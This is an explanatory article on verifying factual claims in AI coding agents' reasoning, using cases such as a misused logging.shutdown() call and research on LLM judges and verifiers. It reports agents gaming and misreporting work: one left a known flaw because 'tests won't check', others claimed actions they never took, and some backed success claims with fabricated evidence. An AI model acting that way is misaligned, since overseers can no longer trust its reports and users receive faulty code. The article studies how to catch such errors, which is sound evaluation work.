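# Checking the claims in AI reasoning against code, documentation and specifications

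## Claims, judges and evidence

Evidence-based checking of AI reasoning compares the factual statements in a language model's written reasoning with outside material, such as source code, documentation, written requirements or the behaviour of a running program. Current models write out steps before answering programming tasks, and many of those steps state facts about how existing code behaves or what the user wants. Researchers and developers often have a second model grade the steps, but if it only reads them, it can easily give a good grade to a false statement in fluent technical prose.

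### The logging.shutdown() case

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyze one such error in *Beyond Output Correctness*. The task came from CoderEval, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that draws on functions from real open-source projects. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, had to write the body of a Python function with little information beyond its name, `_reset_logging`. Logging records messages about what a program is doing. In Python, code sends these messages through objects called loggers, and handlers carry them to a file or a screen. Resetting logging means returning the loggers and handlers to their starting state so that the program can set up logging again and continue.

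DeepSeek-R1 wrote a ten-step plan, and the code followed it closely. The first step was to import the logging module, and the second was to call `logging.shutdown()` "to flush and close all handlers", which means writing out any waiting messages and closing the channels. The remaining steps removed the handlers from every logger, reset the message levels to their defaults and lifted any global block on messages, using a lock to keep other parts of the program from interfering.

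The trouble is in the second step. The documentation of Python's *logging* module says that a program should call `shutdown()` when it exits, and that "no further use of the logging system should be made after this call". In *Problems using logging module with idle*, Sajip (2008) answered a bug report by explaining that `shutdown()` exists mainly to flush output at exit and does not fully reverse `basicConfig()`, which sets up logging. Thirteen days later, Sajip added the rule to the documentation in a change that jJ quotes in *logging shutdown*. To reconfigure the main logger while the program runs, the same documentation offers `basicConfig()` with the option `force=True`, which first removes and closes that logger's old handlers.

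Two graders that read only the reasoning missed the problem. CaSE gave the chain 3 out of 3 and marked all ten steps correct, relevant and coherent, and SocREVAL gave it 4 out of 5. A third, ReCEval, scored it just below the middle of its scale, but only because it wrongly flagged two compatible steps as contradictory. VERA, which could search the web, found the exit rule and scored the chain 0.333 on a scale from 0 to 1.

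Li and colleagues picked this case to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. The models are also old. CaSE and SocREVAL ran on GPT-4, and VERA ran on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A current model might well recall the rule from training without searching, but it couldn't do that for a private project that wasn't in its training data.

### What the graders were grading

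The ten steps make up a reasoning chain, which is the sequence of written steps that a model produces on the way to an answer. A claim is the smallest statement in a chain that someone can judge true or false on its own. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* that a claim must keep the details that the chain attaches to it, such as its subject, conditions and scope. They do not count plans, open questions or notes on progress as claims. For example, "next, open the configuration file" is a plan, so it is neither true nor false.

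The second step of the logging chain includes the explicit claim that `shutdown()` flushes and closes all handlers, which is true and matches the documentation almost word for word. The step also relies on an unstated assumption that the function is a suitable way to reset logging in a program that will keep running, but the documentation contradicts this. A grader that checked only the explicit claim would pass the step even if it had the right documentation page.

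Evidence is material outside the reasoning that bears on a claim. A judge is a language model that grades an output from the text it is given, and a verifier is a system, usually a model with tools, that gathers evidence before it gives a verdict. CaSE and SocREVAL acted as judges here, and VERA acted as a verifier. A verifier is not necessarily right where a judge is wrong, because the judge may already know the answer and the verifier may find the wrong page or misread the right one.

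For each claim a verifier can return one of three verdicts:

- **Supported**: the evidence confirms the claim. "`shutdown()` closes all handlers" is an example.
- **Refuted**: the evidence contradicts it, as with "`shutdown()` is a suitable step in a reset at runtime". Only a refuted claim counts as a false claim.
- **Unresolved**: the evidence settles nothing either way. The logging chain assumes that the project wants every logger stripped of its handlers, and the task's few words neither confirm nor exclude that.

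The three verdicts come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a fact-checking dataset in which annotators labelled 185,445 claims against Wikipedia as supported, refuted or "not enough info". Annotators were told to be cautious. For example, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships.

Wang and colleagues apply that caution to code. In their study, evidence refutes a claim only if both concern the same subject under the same conditions and scope. For instance, a page about one version of a library may not settle a claim about another version.

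### Where the evidence is kept

A software project lives in a repository, which holds all its files and their history. When someone reports a bug or asks for a feature, a programmer responds with a patch, a set of edits to those files. The specification states what the program or change must do. It can be a long formal document, but it is often just the text of the bug report or, as with `_reset_logging`, a function's name and a few words.

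Tests are programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The experiments in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. Each issue comes with two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the patch, to show that it fixes the problem. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch, to show that it has not broken what they cover.

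A coding agent is a model that works on a repository over many steps by reading files, running commands and editing. Its trace is the record of those steps, including each tool call and what it returned. A verifier has to separate what the agent wrote in the trace from what the tools returned. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatically written verifiers, gives the example of an agent that writes that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. Only the database shows whether the booking was cancelled. Similarly, "all tests pass" in an agent's closing message is a claim that the verifier has to check against evidence, in this case the output of the test run.

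Which evidence counts depends on the claim. The source code or a program run can settle a claim about how existing code behaves. A claim about how a library's makers intend it to be used should be checked against its documentation, and a claim about what the user wants against the specification. In the logging chain, for example, a test run on one version of Python might have shown no visible harm from calling `shutdown()`, but the call would still break the documented rule.

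### Truth, validity and success

It is easy to confuse whether a claim is true, whether a step follows from the steps before it, and whether the final output works. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey, calls the corresponding criteria groundedness, validity and utility. It has another criterion, coherence, for whether a step's preconditions have already appeared. Its example is the statement that Einstein died in 1965, when he actually died in 1955. The statement is ungrounded if the source material gives 1955. It is also invalid if earlier steps have established that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, because those premises lead to 1955.

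A small programming example shows how the three differ. Suppose a model has to return the largest number in a list and plans to use Python's `sorted()`, which returns a new list in ascending order and leaves the original unchanged.

One chain contains the false claim that `sorted()` rearranges the original list, so the next step is to copy the list, sort the copy and take the last number. That step follows from the claim, and the code works, although the copy is unnecessary. Another chain contains the true claim that `sorted()` gives ascending order, but the next step is an invalid inference that the largest number comes first, and the code returns the smallest number. In a third chain, every claim is true and every step follows, ending with "take the last number", but the code is wrong because it takes the first.

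Wang and colleagues describe false claims that agents made while working on real software projects. One agent had to add a "quirk", a small workaround for websites that don't work properly, to the web browser qutebrowser. It claimed that all existing quirks use automatically generated names, but a programmer chose the name of the one for Google Docs. The false claim did no harm because the new quirk did use a generated name. In flipt, another project in the study, an agent wrote a function to reject invalid settings for the Redis database and claimed that the program would call it automatically on loading. The program checks only the top level of its settings, so it never called the function and the patch accepted the invalid settings.

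"Works" also needs care, because in practice it usually means "passes the tests". The qutebrowser patch passed, but it adds an array method that wrongly shows up when a script loops over a list. The agent knew about this flaw and left it in because "tests won't check", and the tests did miss it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, had annotators assess 1,023 reasoning chains from three models, each with the resulting code. Of the 210 solutions that passed their tests, 25 (12%) had faulty reasoning. Of the 241 chains that the annotators judged correct, 56 (23%) ended in failing code, although the paper's abstract gives this figure as 18.5%.

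The logging chain belongs to this collection, in which the annotators' labels for DeepSeek-R1's CoderEval chains match the test results exactly. All 160 chains that they marked wrong, presumably including the logging chain, had failing code, and all 70 that they marked correct had passing code. For the other two models, the labels and test results sometimes disagree on the same tasks. The annotators had the reference solution and the error messages when they studied failed samples, which may have biased their judgment of the reasoning towards the outcome. On DeepSeek-R1's 230 chains, a grader that only predicted the test results correctly would get a perfect score for judging reasoning.

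A model can reason soundly and still write bad code if it doesn't carry out its own plan. *Decalage* (2026) measured this for small models. Even when the prompt asked for secure code, about half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check (a line that tests a condition before going on) contained no recognisable check. The paper detected checks by matching text patterns, so it would have missed any written in an unusual form. The reasoning was still informative, since only 17% of functions had a check when the reasoning mentioned none.

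Looking up claims cannot show whether the written chain reflects the computation that produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. A chain could consist entirely of true claims and have had no influence on the code. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that graders should assess faithfulness alongside validity, because the accuracy of final answers gives little help in working out why a model succeeded or failed.

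### Measuring a grader

Measuring a grader requires reasoning chains that people have already found to be correct or incorrect. A grader misses an error when it gives wrong reasoning a good grade, and raises a false alarm when it gives correct reasoning a bad one. If a grader gives scores, someone has to choose the cutoff between good and bad. Li and colleagues use the midpoint of each grader's scale, so SocREVAL's 4 out of 5 for the logging chain counts as a missed error.

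The numbers in this table are invented. They show how a verifier might grade 100 chains, of which 20 are wrong.

| Invented example | Wrong chains | Correct chains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad grade | 15 | 10 (false alarms) | 25 |
| Good grade | 5 (missed errors) | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the verifier's bad grades that went to wrong chains, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of the wrong chains that it caught, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Raising one can lower the other. If the verifier gave every chain a bad grade, its recall would be 100% and its precision 20%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here, and it is low if either of them is low.

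Accuracy, the share of all grades that were right, is 85% in the table, only five percentage points more than a grader would get by approving everything and finding no errors. Accuracy becomes more misleading as errors become rarer. Google gives an example in its course material on these measures: if a class makes up 1% of the data, a model that never predicts that class is useless but still 99% accurate.

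Precision also takes less work to measure than recall, because people need to review only what the verifier flagged. To measure recall, they must find the errors it missed. Wang and colleagues had people review a sample of the claims their verifier refuted, but didn't search for false claims among those it didn't refute because that would have taken too much work. Their count of false claims is therefore a lower bound. Papers also differ in whether precision and recall refer to detecting wrong reasoning chains or correct ones.

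AUROC measures how well a grader ranks chains, without requiring a threshold between good and bad grades. It is the chance that the grader scores a random correct chain above a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two correct chains score 0.9 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct chain scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. However, a grader that gave every correct chain 0.9 and every incorrect one 0.8 would have an AUROC of 1 but miss every error if the threshold were 0.5.

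## Why judges accept plausible but false reasoning

A judge that reads only a reasoning chain often lacks facts it needs to grade the chain correctly, which limits its accuracy however capable it is. Experiments also show that a fluent explanation can make a judge accept a wrong answer it would otherwise have rejected, even when the judge has the evidence.

### Claims that the text cannot settle

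Suppose a coding agent writes, "`find_user()` returns `None` when the user does not exist, so I will check for `None`." (`None` is Python's value for "nothing".) This is true in one company's repository, but in another company's, a function with the same name raises an exception, which stops the program unless other code handles it. The agent could write the same sentence in response to the same request in either repository.

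Suppose the same request and the same sentence of reasoning occur with two repositories, and the sentence is true of only one of them. A judge that sees only the request and the sentence has the same input in both cases, so if it gives the same verdict, it is wrong about one repository. If the judge's output is partly random, its verdict may change between runs, but not because of the code.

The best accuracy such a judge can reach depends on how often claims like this are true. Let *p* be P(true | text), the probability that the claim is true given everything the judge can see, and let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts it. The chance of a correct verdict is then

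*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

This value is linear in *a*, so it is highest when *a* is 0 or 1. The judge does best to accept every such claim if *p* is above one half and to reject every one if *p* is below it. Its best possible accuracy is the larger of P(true | text) and P(false | text).

For example, if 1,000 claims look equally plausible and 900 are true, a judge that accepts them all is right 90% of the time but catches none of the 100 false claims. If it instead rejects 100 claims at random, it catches about 10 false ones, wrongly rejects about 90 true ones, and is right about 82% of the time.

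Real text usually contains some clues about which claims are false. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claims sound odd, and 60 of those are false. A judge that rejects the odd ones catches 60 of the 100 false claims, and its accuracy rises to 92%. The other 40 false claims are among the 900 that sound fine, and closer reading won't find them unless the text contains another clue. A verifier can find them by opening the file that defines `find_user()`, because after seeing the code it can be nearly certain whether a claim is true.

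Judges can also err by rejecting too much. If most claims in a group are false, a judge that can't check them does best to reject them all. Judges can be too strict for other reasons as well. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on three benchmarks of short programs by asking whether the code met its written requirements, without letting the models run it. The models often rejected correct code, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. Since the models had both the requirements and the program, missing information is unlikely to be the main cause.

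### The errors in CodeRQ-Bench

Li and colleagues took the `logging.shutdown()` case from CodeRQ-Bench, a benchmark they built to test graders of reasoning about code. It contains 732 reasoning chains in four datasets.

| Dataset | What the model had to do | Correct chains | Incorrect chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval-RE | Write a function for an open-source project | 70 | 160 |
| SWEbench-RE | Fix a GitHub issue | 21 | 90 |
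| ClassEval-RE | Summarize what a piece of code does | 112 | 27 |
| DebugBench-RE | Decide whether a short program has a bug | 153 | 99 |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning chains in the first two datasets, and their labels come from the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote the chains in the other two. Three experts labelled each of these chains independently, then discussed the 4% or so on which they disagreed.

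The error analysis covers three graders. ReCEval splits each step into premises and a conclusion, then uses a small language model trained on ordinary prose to estimate whether the conclusion follows. SocREVAL has GPT-4 write its own answer to the task before it grades the chain. CaSE has GPT-4 score each step for relevance and coherence, using only the earlier steps as context.

Together the graders misjudged 1,069 cases, with 709 missed errors and 360 false alarms. If each grader scored each chain once, they gave 2,196 grades and got 49% of them wrong, about the same as random guessing. They passed 63% of the incorrect chains and failed 34% of the correct ones.

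Li and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 diagnose every misjudged case and group the diagnoses into five causes. A case can have more than one cause. The percentages show how the cases under each cause divide between the two types of error.

| What the grader did wrong | Graders | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not check claims against outside evidence | All three | 85.4% | 14.6% |
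| Did not notice or allow for an ambiguous task | All three | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Compared the chain with an answer it had written itself | SocREVAL | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Combined the scores for single steps badly | ReCEval, CaSE | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| Misread statements about code | ReCEval | 9.0% | 91.0% |

Missed errors make up 66% of all misjudged cases, so they are overrepresented where the grader lacked evidence. This fits the information argument, that a grader tends to accept a plausible claim it can't check.

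The two causes that mostly produced false alarms are design faults that a better grader could avoid without outside evidence. One correct chain explained how to turn a version number such as "3.11" into a pair of integers by splitting the text at the dot, converting the parts and returning them. ReCEval scored it 0.21 out of 1 because its language model treated "split", "convert" and "return" as possible contradictions. CaSE gave full marks to 16 of the 18 steps in another correct chain but scored the whole chain 1 out of 3, because two section headings had received zeros and those zeros determined the overall score under the scoring rule.

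The analysis has some weaknesses. People reviewed only 65 of GPT-5.2's diagnoses and found 61 of them valid. The prompt also told GPT-5.2 which label was right and asked what capability the grader lacked, so it would have attributed the error to the grader even where the label was wrong. Where GPT-5.2 diagnosed missing evidence, the grader might not have used that evidence well. The graders also run on old models, so the 49% error rate is weak evidence about judges built today.

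### The "silenced arguments" case

SocREVAL's own answers caused problems in a task that asked DeepSeek-R1 to write a function `get_silent_args`. The only description of the function was that it should return a list of the names of "silenced" arguments. Arguments here are the options a user types when starting a program from the command line. The model assumed that the program read them with Python's *argparse* library.

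DeepSeek-R1's plan was to collect the names of the arguments whose value is `False`. The task doesn't define "silenced" as `False`, and in *argparse* an option can be `False` simply because that is its default or because the user didn't type it. The annotators marked the reasoning chain incorrect.

SocREVAL gave the chain 5 out of 5. Its GPT-4 judge first wrote its own solution, which also collected the arguments whose value is `False`, then compared the two and found that they agreed. VERA, which doesn't write a reference answer, gave the chain 0.333 out of 1 and pointed out that a `False` value depends on how the program defines its options.

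Agreement between two answers is good evidence that they are right only if they are unlikely to share a mistake. Suppose a word has two possible meanings and each of two models picks the right one 60% of the time. If the models choose independently, both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 36 of 52 cases, or 69%. If they always make the same choice, they are still right only 60% of the time. Models trained on much of the same public code probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

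A second model's opinion has the same problem if it is also a guess. To find out what "silenced" means here, someone has to look at the code that calls the function or ask the developers.

### The effect of fluent reasoning

A judge may also become more lenient just because it sees an argument for the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with general-knowledge and mathematics questions. One model answered each question and wrote out its reasoning. Judges then assessed each answer twice, once without the reasoning and once with it.

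The table shows how often four of the judges accepted wrong answers to 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The rates are shares of the wrong answers, converted from the paper's shares of all answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 23.2% of the questions correctly, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4%.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, no reasoning shown | Same, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, no reasoning shown | Same, with reasoning |
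|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The small model's reasoning misled the weak judge but helped two of the strong ones, which found mistakes in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter overall and rejected 44% of correct answers, up from 9%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, all four judges accepted most of the wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning is so plausible and well organized that even strong judges believe it.

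Their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show that a judge's accuracy can rise even as it accepts more wrong answers. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the 500 problems, which left 30 wrong answers. When the same model judged all 500 answers, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning. Most of the apparent improvement came from accepting nearly every answer, since accepting all of them would have scored 94%.

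In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into each chain, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. They left the answers unchanged, and 44.8% of them were correct. When the sentences came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. When they came at the end, GPT-4o's rate fell only to 39.2%. The judges were evidently reacting to how smoothly the text read, although a careful human might also distrust an argument that contains irrelevant statements.

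All these judges had to give a one-word verdict without reasoning first, which is a serious handicap. None of the questions were about code.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges, including newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, so it had the evidence it needed. The experiment changed only the explanation that came with the answer.

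The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, and 29.7% when they saw a short, ordinary justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments, written with 41 techniques, had about the same effect. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

There are two ways to read this. The explanations may have made the judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they may have made the judges readier to accept any answer. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *R* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

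- *d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*) measures how well the judge tells wrong answers from correct ones, and
- *c* = ½ [*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)] measures how strict it is.

Using the averages above, *d′* rises from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.61 with one, while *c* falls from −0.46 to −0.84. With an explanation, the judges were about as good at telling the answers apart but much less strict. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the values for each judge separately.

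The judges became lenient only when the explanation supported the specific answer. Empty text in the form of an explanation made them slightly stricter, and an explanation for a different question made them much stricter.

Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations of wrong answers. On a set of easy questions, which the judges answered with 93% average accuracy on their own, they rejected 84% of wrong answers presented without explanations and 77% of those presented with persuasive ones. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted the effect in the main test, but Luna was susceptible on another dataset. Telling the judges to be conservative helped some models a lot and others not at all.

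The evidence for code is more mixed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three judges, including GPT-6 Sol, on patches that 35 coding agents had written for the same 250 issues. The judges saw the repository's name, the issue's text and the patch. They were more likely to accept a failed patch if a more capable agent had written it, even after the analysis adjusted for differences between the issues. A likely explanation is that stronger agents' failed patches look more like real fixes, which would mean that judging gets harder as agents improve.

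In a randomized test from the same study, the judges saw the agent's closing message with some of the patches. The message did not make them accept more failed patches, so accompanying prose doesn't always sway a judge. A closing message may be less persuasive than a full chain of reasoning, but no experiment here compares the two on the same patches.

### What a judge can check without looking anything up

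The information argument applies only if the judge has no other way to learn whether a claim is true. If the text contains everything needed, the judge can work out the answer. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested this with 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. They replaced one step in each with a version that sounded reasonable but didn't follow from the step before. Judges saw the solution up to and including the replaced step and had to decide whether that step followed.

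GPT-4.1 caught 83% of the bad steps, o4-mini 92% and DeepSeek-V3.1 95%. DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 30% of the original, correct steps, compared with 10–11% for the other two. The judges did worse when they had to find the error in a complete solution. They identified the faulty step in 56–68% of cases and reported errors in 40–55% of the correct solutions. All three models date from 2025, and current ones are much better at mathematics, but the test still shows that a judge can catch most logical errors without looking anything up.

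A judge can also remember facts from its training. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how much Claude Opus 5.5 remembers about Django, a popular Python framework for building websites. They gave it only the text of real issues and asked it to write the official fixes. On average, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the issue text did not contain. For 38 of the 67 issues, it reproduced every such line. A judge that knows a public project this well can often recognize a false claim about it.

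But remembering the official fix did not make the model a reliable reviewer. Shen and colleagues gave it the repository and the ability to run tests, and had it review 90 patches by coding agents, each at three effort settings. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests or a comparison with the official fix showed that 55 were wrong. Memory of the official fix seemed decisive in 48 of the reviews of wrong patches, and the model accepted the patch in 34 of them (71%). It accepted the patch in 54 of the other 117 (46%). The patches in the first group may just have been harder to judge, so this doesn't prove that memory caused the errors. But a reviewer that remembers the official fix may look for a resemblance to it and check the patch's behaviour less carefully.

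The study also shows that access to evidence isn't enough if the reviewer doesn't use it. Opus accepted 37 of the 55 wrong patches at the low effort setting and 25 at the high setting. In 18 of the low-effort reviews, it did no reasoning before the verdict. It accepted all 18 patches, 6 of which were wrong. These figures may overstate the error rates, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked.

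Memory of the issues is also uneven. When Shen and colleagues repeated the recall test, 9 of the 67 issues moved between the full-recall and partial-recall groups. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) mentions earlier work by Liang and colleagues, who found that models did worse on issues from outside SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes. The models may have done worse because they had not memorized those issues, but the issues may also have been harder.

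Without looking anything up, a strong judge can check that 17 × 24 is 408, that a conclusion follows from the steps before it, and often that a claim about a popular library matches its documentation. For a library, it also needs the version the project uses, because the behaviour it learned in training may have changed since.

Even a more capable model can't reliably verify claims about private code that was in neither its training data nor its prompt. It might guess better what `find_user()` returns, since programmers follow habits, but it couldn't tell apart two repositories that are both consistent with the text it was given. The same applies to code that changed after the model's training ended, the output of a test run that the judge can't see, and wishes that the user never wrote down.

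One sentence can contain both a claim about the code and an inference from it. In "`find_user()` returns `None` when the user does not exist, so I will check for `None`", a judge can tell from the sentence alone that the check makes sense if the function returns `None`. The judge needs the repository to verify that the function does return `None`.

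## Splitting reasoning into claims, and what checking them finds

A coding agent's reasoning on one task can run to tens of thousands of words, and most of it doesn't state anything a verifier could look up, so the verifier first has to pick out the claims. In an October 2026 study, Wang and colleagues did this for 400 runs of coding agents, then traced failed patches back to false claims.

The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long tasks in real repositories. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, attempted each task: an older and a newer model from each of DeepSeek and Qwen. All four used mini-swe-agent, a simple program that runs a model's commands and returns the output. The sample includes only tasks on which every model finished normally and submitted a patch. Of the 400 runs, 212 solved the task and 188 failed.

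### Which statements count

Wang and colleagues count a statement as a claim if it matters to the task and someone can judge it using the task description, the original repository or outside documentation, without looking at the agent's own edits. Tentative and mistaken conclusions also count. The researchers sorted the claims into four types.

| Type | What the claim is about | Example | Share of claims |
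|---|---|---|---|
| Existing code | How the original code or a library behaves | The `type` option in *argparse* expects a function that converts text into the desired value | 43.9% |
| Gap | Where the original code falls short of the task | The `run` method discards a result that it should return | 2.3% |
| Requirement | What the task asks for | `CommandParser` must raise `EmptyCommandError` when there is no command | 31.9% |
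| Fix mechanism | Whether a particular method would meet a requirement | Going through the matching patterns in reverse order gives precedence to the newest value | 22.0% |

A claim about a fix mechanism is a prediction of what a change would achieve, so it can be false, unlike a plan. Agents sometimes make such claims very early. In the first of 63 steps in one run, before running any command, Qwen3.6 wrote that adding a parameter to a cache key would prevent collisions. It had taken the idea from the task description.

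The definition leaves out claims about the agent's new code and about test results, since their truth depends on the agent's edits, so Wang and colleagues' count would not include a false "all tests pass". Some of these claims matter a lot. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed agent runs on command-line tasks and found that in 26% of them, the agent backed up a claim of success with fabricated evidence.

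### Extracting the claims

GPT-5.6 Luna extracted the claims from each of the 28,001 steps separately. It received the agent's reasoning at that step, the task description, and any output the agent had received since its previous step, which helped it identify what phrases like "this function" referred to. It did not receive the official fix or the test results, because they might have influenced how it labelled the claims.

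For each claim, the model returned a restatement that made sense on its own, an exact quote from the reasoning, the claim's type and any files it mentioned. A program then checked that the quote appeared in the reasoning and, if it didn't, repeated the request once. This check can catch a claim with no basis in the text, but not a restatement that changes the meaning of a real quote.

The model extracted 76,537 claims, or 191 per run. An average run had 70 steps, and about 28 of them contained at least one claim. The quotes covered 18.5% of the reasoning text. Most of the rest was about planning edits, looking for files or keeping track of progress. The newer models wrote 3.6 to 3.8 times as much reasoning as their predecessors but made about twice as many claims.

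Two of the researchers checked 2,149 claims from 300 steps and found that 93.3% had been extracted and classified correctly, 2.9% didn't meet the definition of a claim, and 3.8% had the wrong type. They did not look for claims the model had missed, so the true number of claims per run may be higher.

### What splitting can lose

A claim can change meaning when an extractor takes it out of its sentence. For example, "`find_user()` returns `None` when the cache is off" may be true even though "`find_user()` returns `None`" is false as a general statement. Research on this problem mostly concerns ordinary text, but it can also happen with code.

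*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. An extractor might produce only the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A verifier could find that he opposes regulation in health care and refute the claim, although the original sentence was true.

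One study compared four methods of extracting claims from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Depending on the method, 89% to 99% of the claims followed from the original text. But restoring the missing context and searching for evidence again changed the verdict for 11.5% to 13.5% of the claims, including cases where the longer claim brought up different search results.

Another check found far fewer problems. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors reviewed 410 extracted claims. One misrepresented the original text, and 13 (3.2%) made sense only with the surrounding text. The reviewers were checking whether a reader could understand each claim, which is an easier test to pass. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear but could still get the wrong verdict.

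Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. Suppose an agent writes, "The page loads slowly because `get_orders()` opens a new database connection on every call." An extractor might turn this into two claims, that the page loads slowly and that `get_orders()` opens a new connection on every call. Both could be true even if the delay has another cause. In that case, a verifier that checked each claim separately would find no error, and the agent would fix the wrong thing.

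*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in medical answers. GPT-5.4 judged the same answers split either into very small claims or into groups of related clauses. Its F1 for detecting false statements was 0.321 with small claims and 0.431 with groups. On passages where one clause was a cause or condition of another, the scores were 0.304 and 0.387. Rewording the small claims for clarity produced only about a quarter of the improvement on those passages, so most of it came from keeping the clauses together. The advantage of groups often shrank or disappeared with weaker models, or when the model could also see the full answer.

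The loss can be much larger if the extractor forces every claim into a fixed form. In *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026), small models split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, then checked each part. On 1,000 claims from FEVER, splitting reduced the accuracy of Gemma2-9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. Rechecking the full claim against the evidence raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset in which splitting reduced accuracy, this recheck recovered about half of the loss.

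Splitting also creates more chances to reject a true statement. Suppose a verifier wrongly refutes 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent. If it rejects a sentence whenever it refutes any of the claims in it, it wrongly rejects 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of true sentences that contain four claims.

In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) found a loss partly of this kind on short claims for which the verifier already had the evidence. Checking the claims whole gave an F1 of 86.2%, while three ways of splitting them gave 81.1%, 83.6% and 85.9%. The best splitting method kept dates, places and other conditions attached to the main fact. For example, it stored "France has a population of 64.5 million" together with the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments.

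The amount of context given with each claim can change the results a great deal. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) scored the same biographies by the share of claims that the verifier supported. The average was 33% when the verifier saw bare claims such as "He was a director", and 46% after a model had added names and other context. One combination of methods gave 62%. A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, but the differences show that error rates are hard to compare if researchers split the text differently.

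Splitting can still help when a verifier has separate evidence for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports better results in that case, but no improvement or even worse results when the evidence was only for the claim as a whole or the verdicts on the parts were unreliable. Splitting suits code fairly well because a verifier can search the repository separately for each claim.

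Wang and colleagues reduced the risk by requiring each claim to keep its subject, conditions and scope. They also gave the verifier the original quote and all the reasoning from the same step. But they did not test whether checking longer passages would have changed the verdicts.

### How the verifier checked each claim

The verifier was another agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. It worked in a fresh, isolated copy of the original repository, where it could read files, run commands and tests, and fetch official library documentation and source code. It could not see the coding agent's patch, the official fix, the test results or the output of the agent's commands. This kept it from mistaking the agent's edits for the original code, or from judging a claim by whether the run had succeeded.

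The instructions depended on the type of claim:

- For **existing code**, the verifier traced the claimed behaviour through the relevant files.
- For a **gap**, it compared the original code with the requirement to see whether the code fell short where the agent had said it did.
- For a **requirement**, it worked out from the task description what the program should do, then looked for an input on which the agent's version would give a different result.
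- For a **fix mechanism**, it looked for a case in which the method would fail under the conditions stated in the claim.

The verifier had to cite evidence whenever it supported or refuted a claim. A program rejected the submission if any claim lacked a verdict or if the verifier cited a passage it had not recorded.

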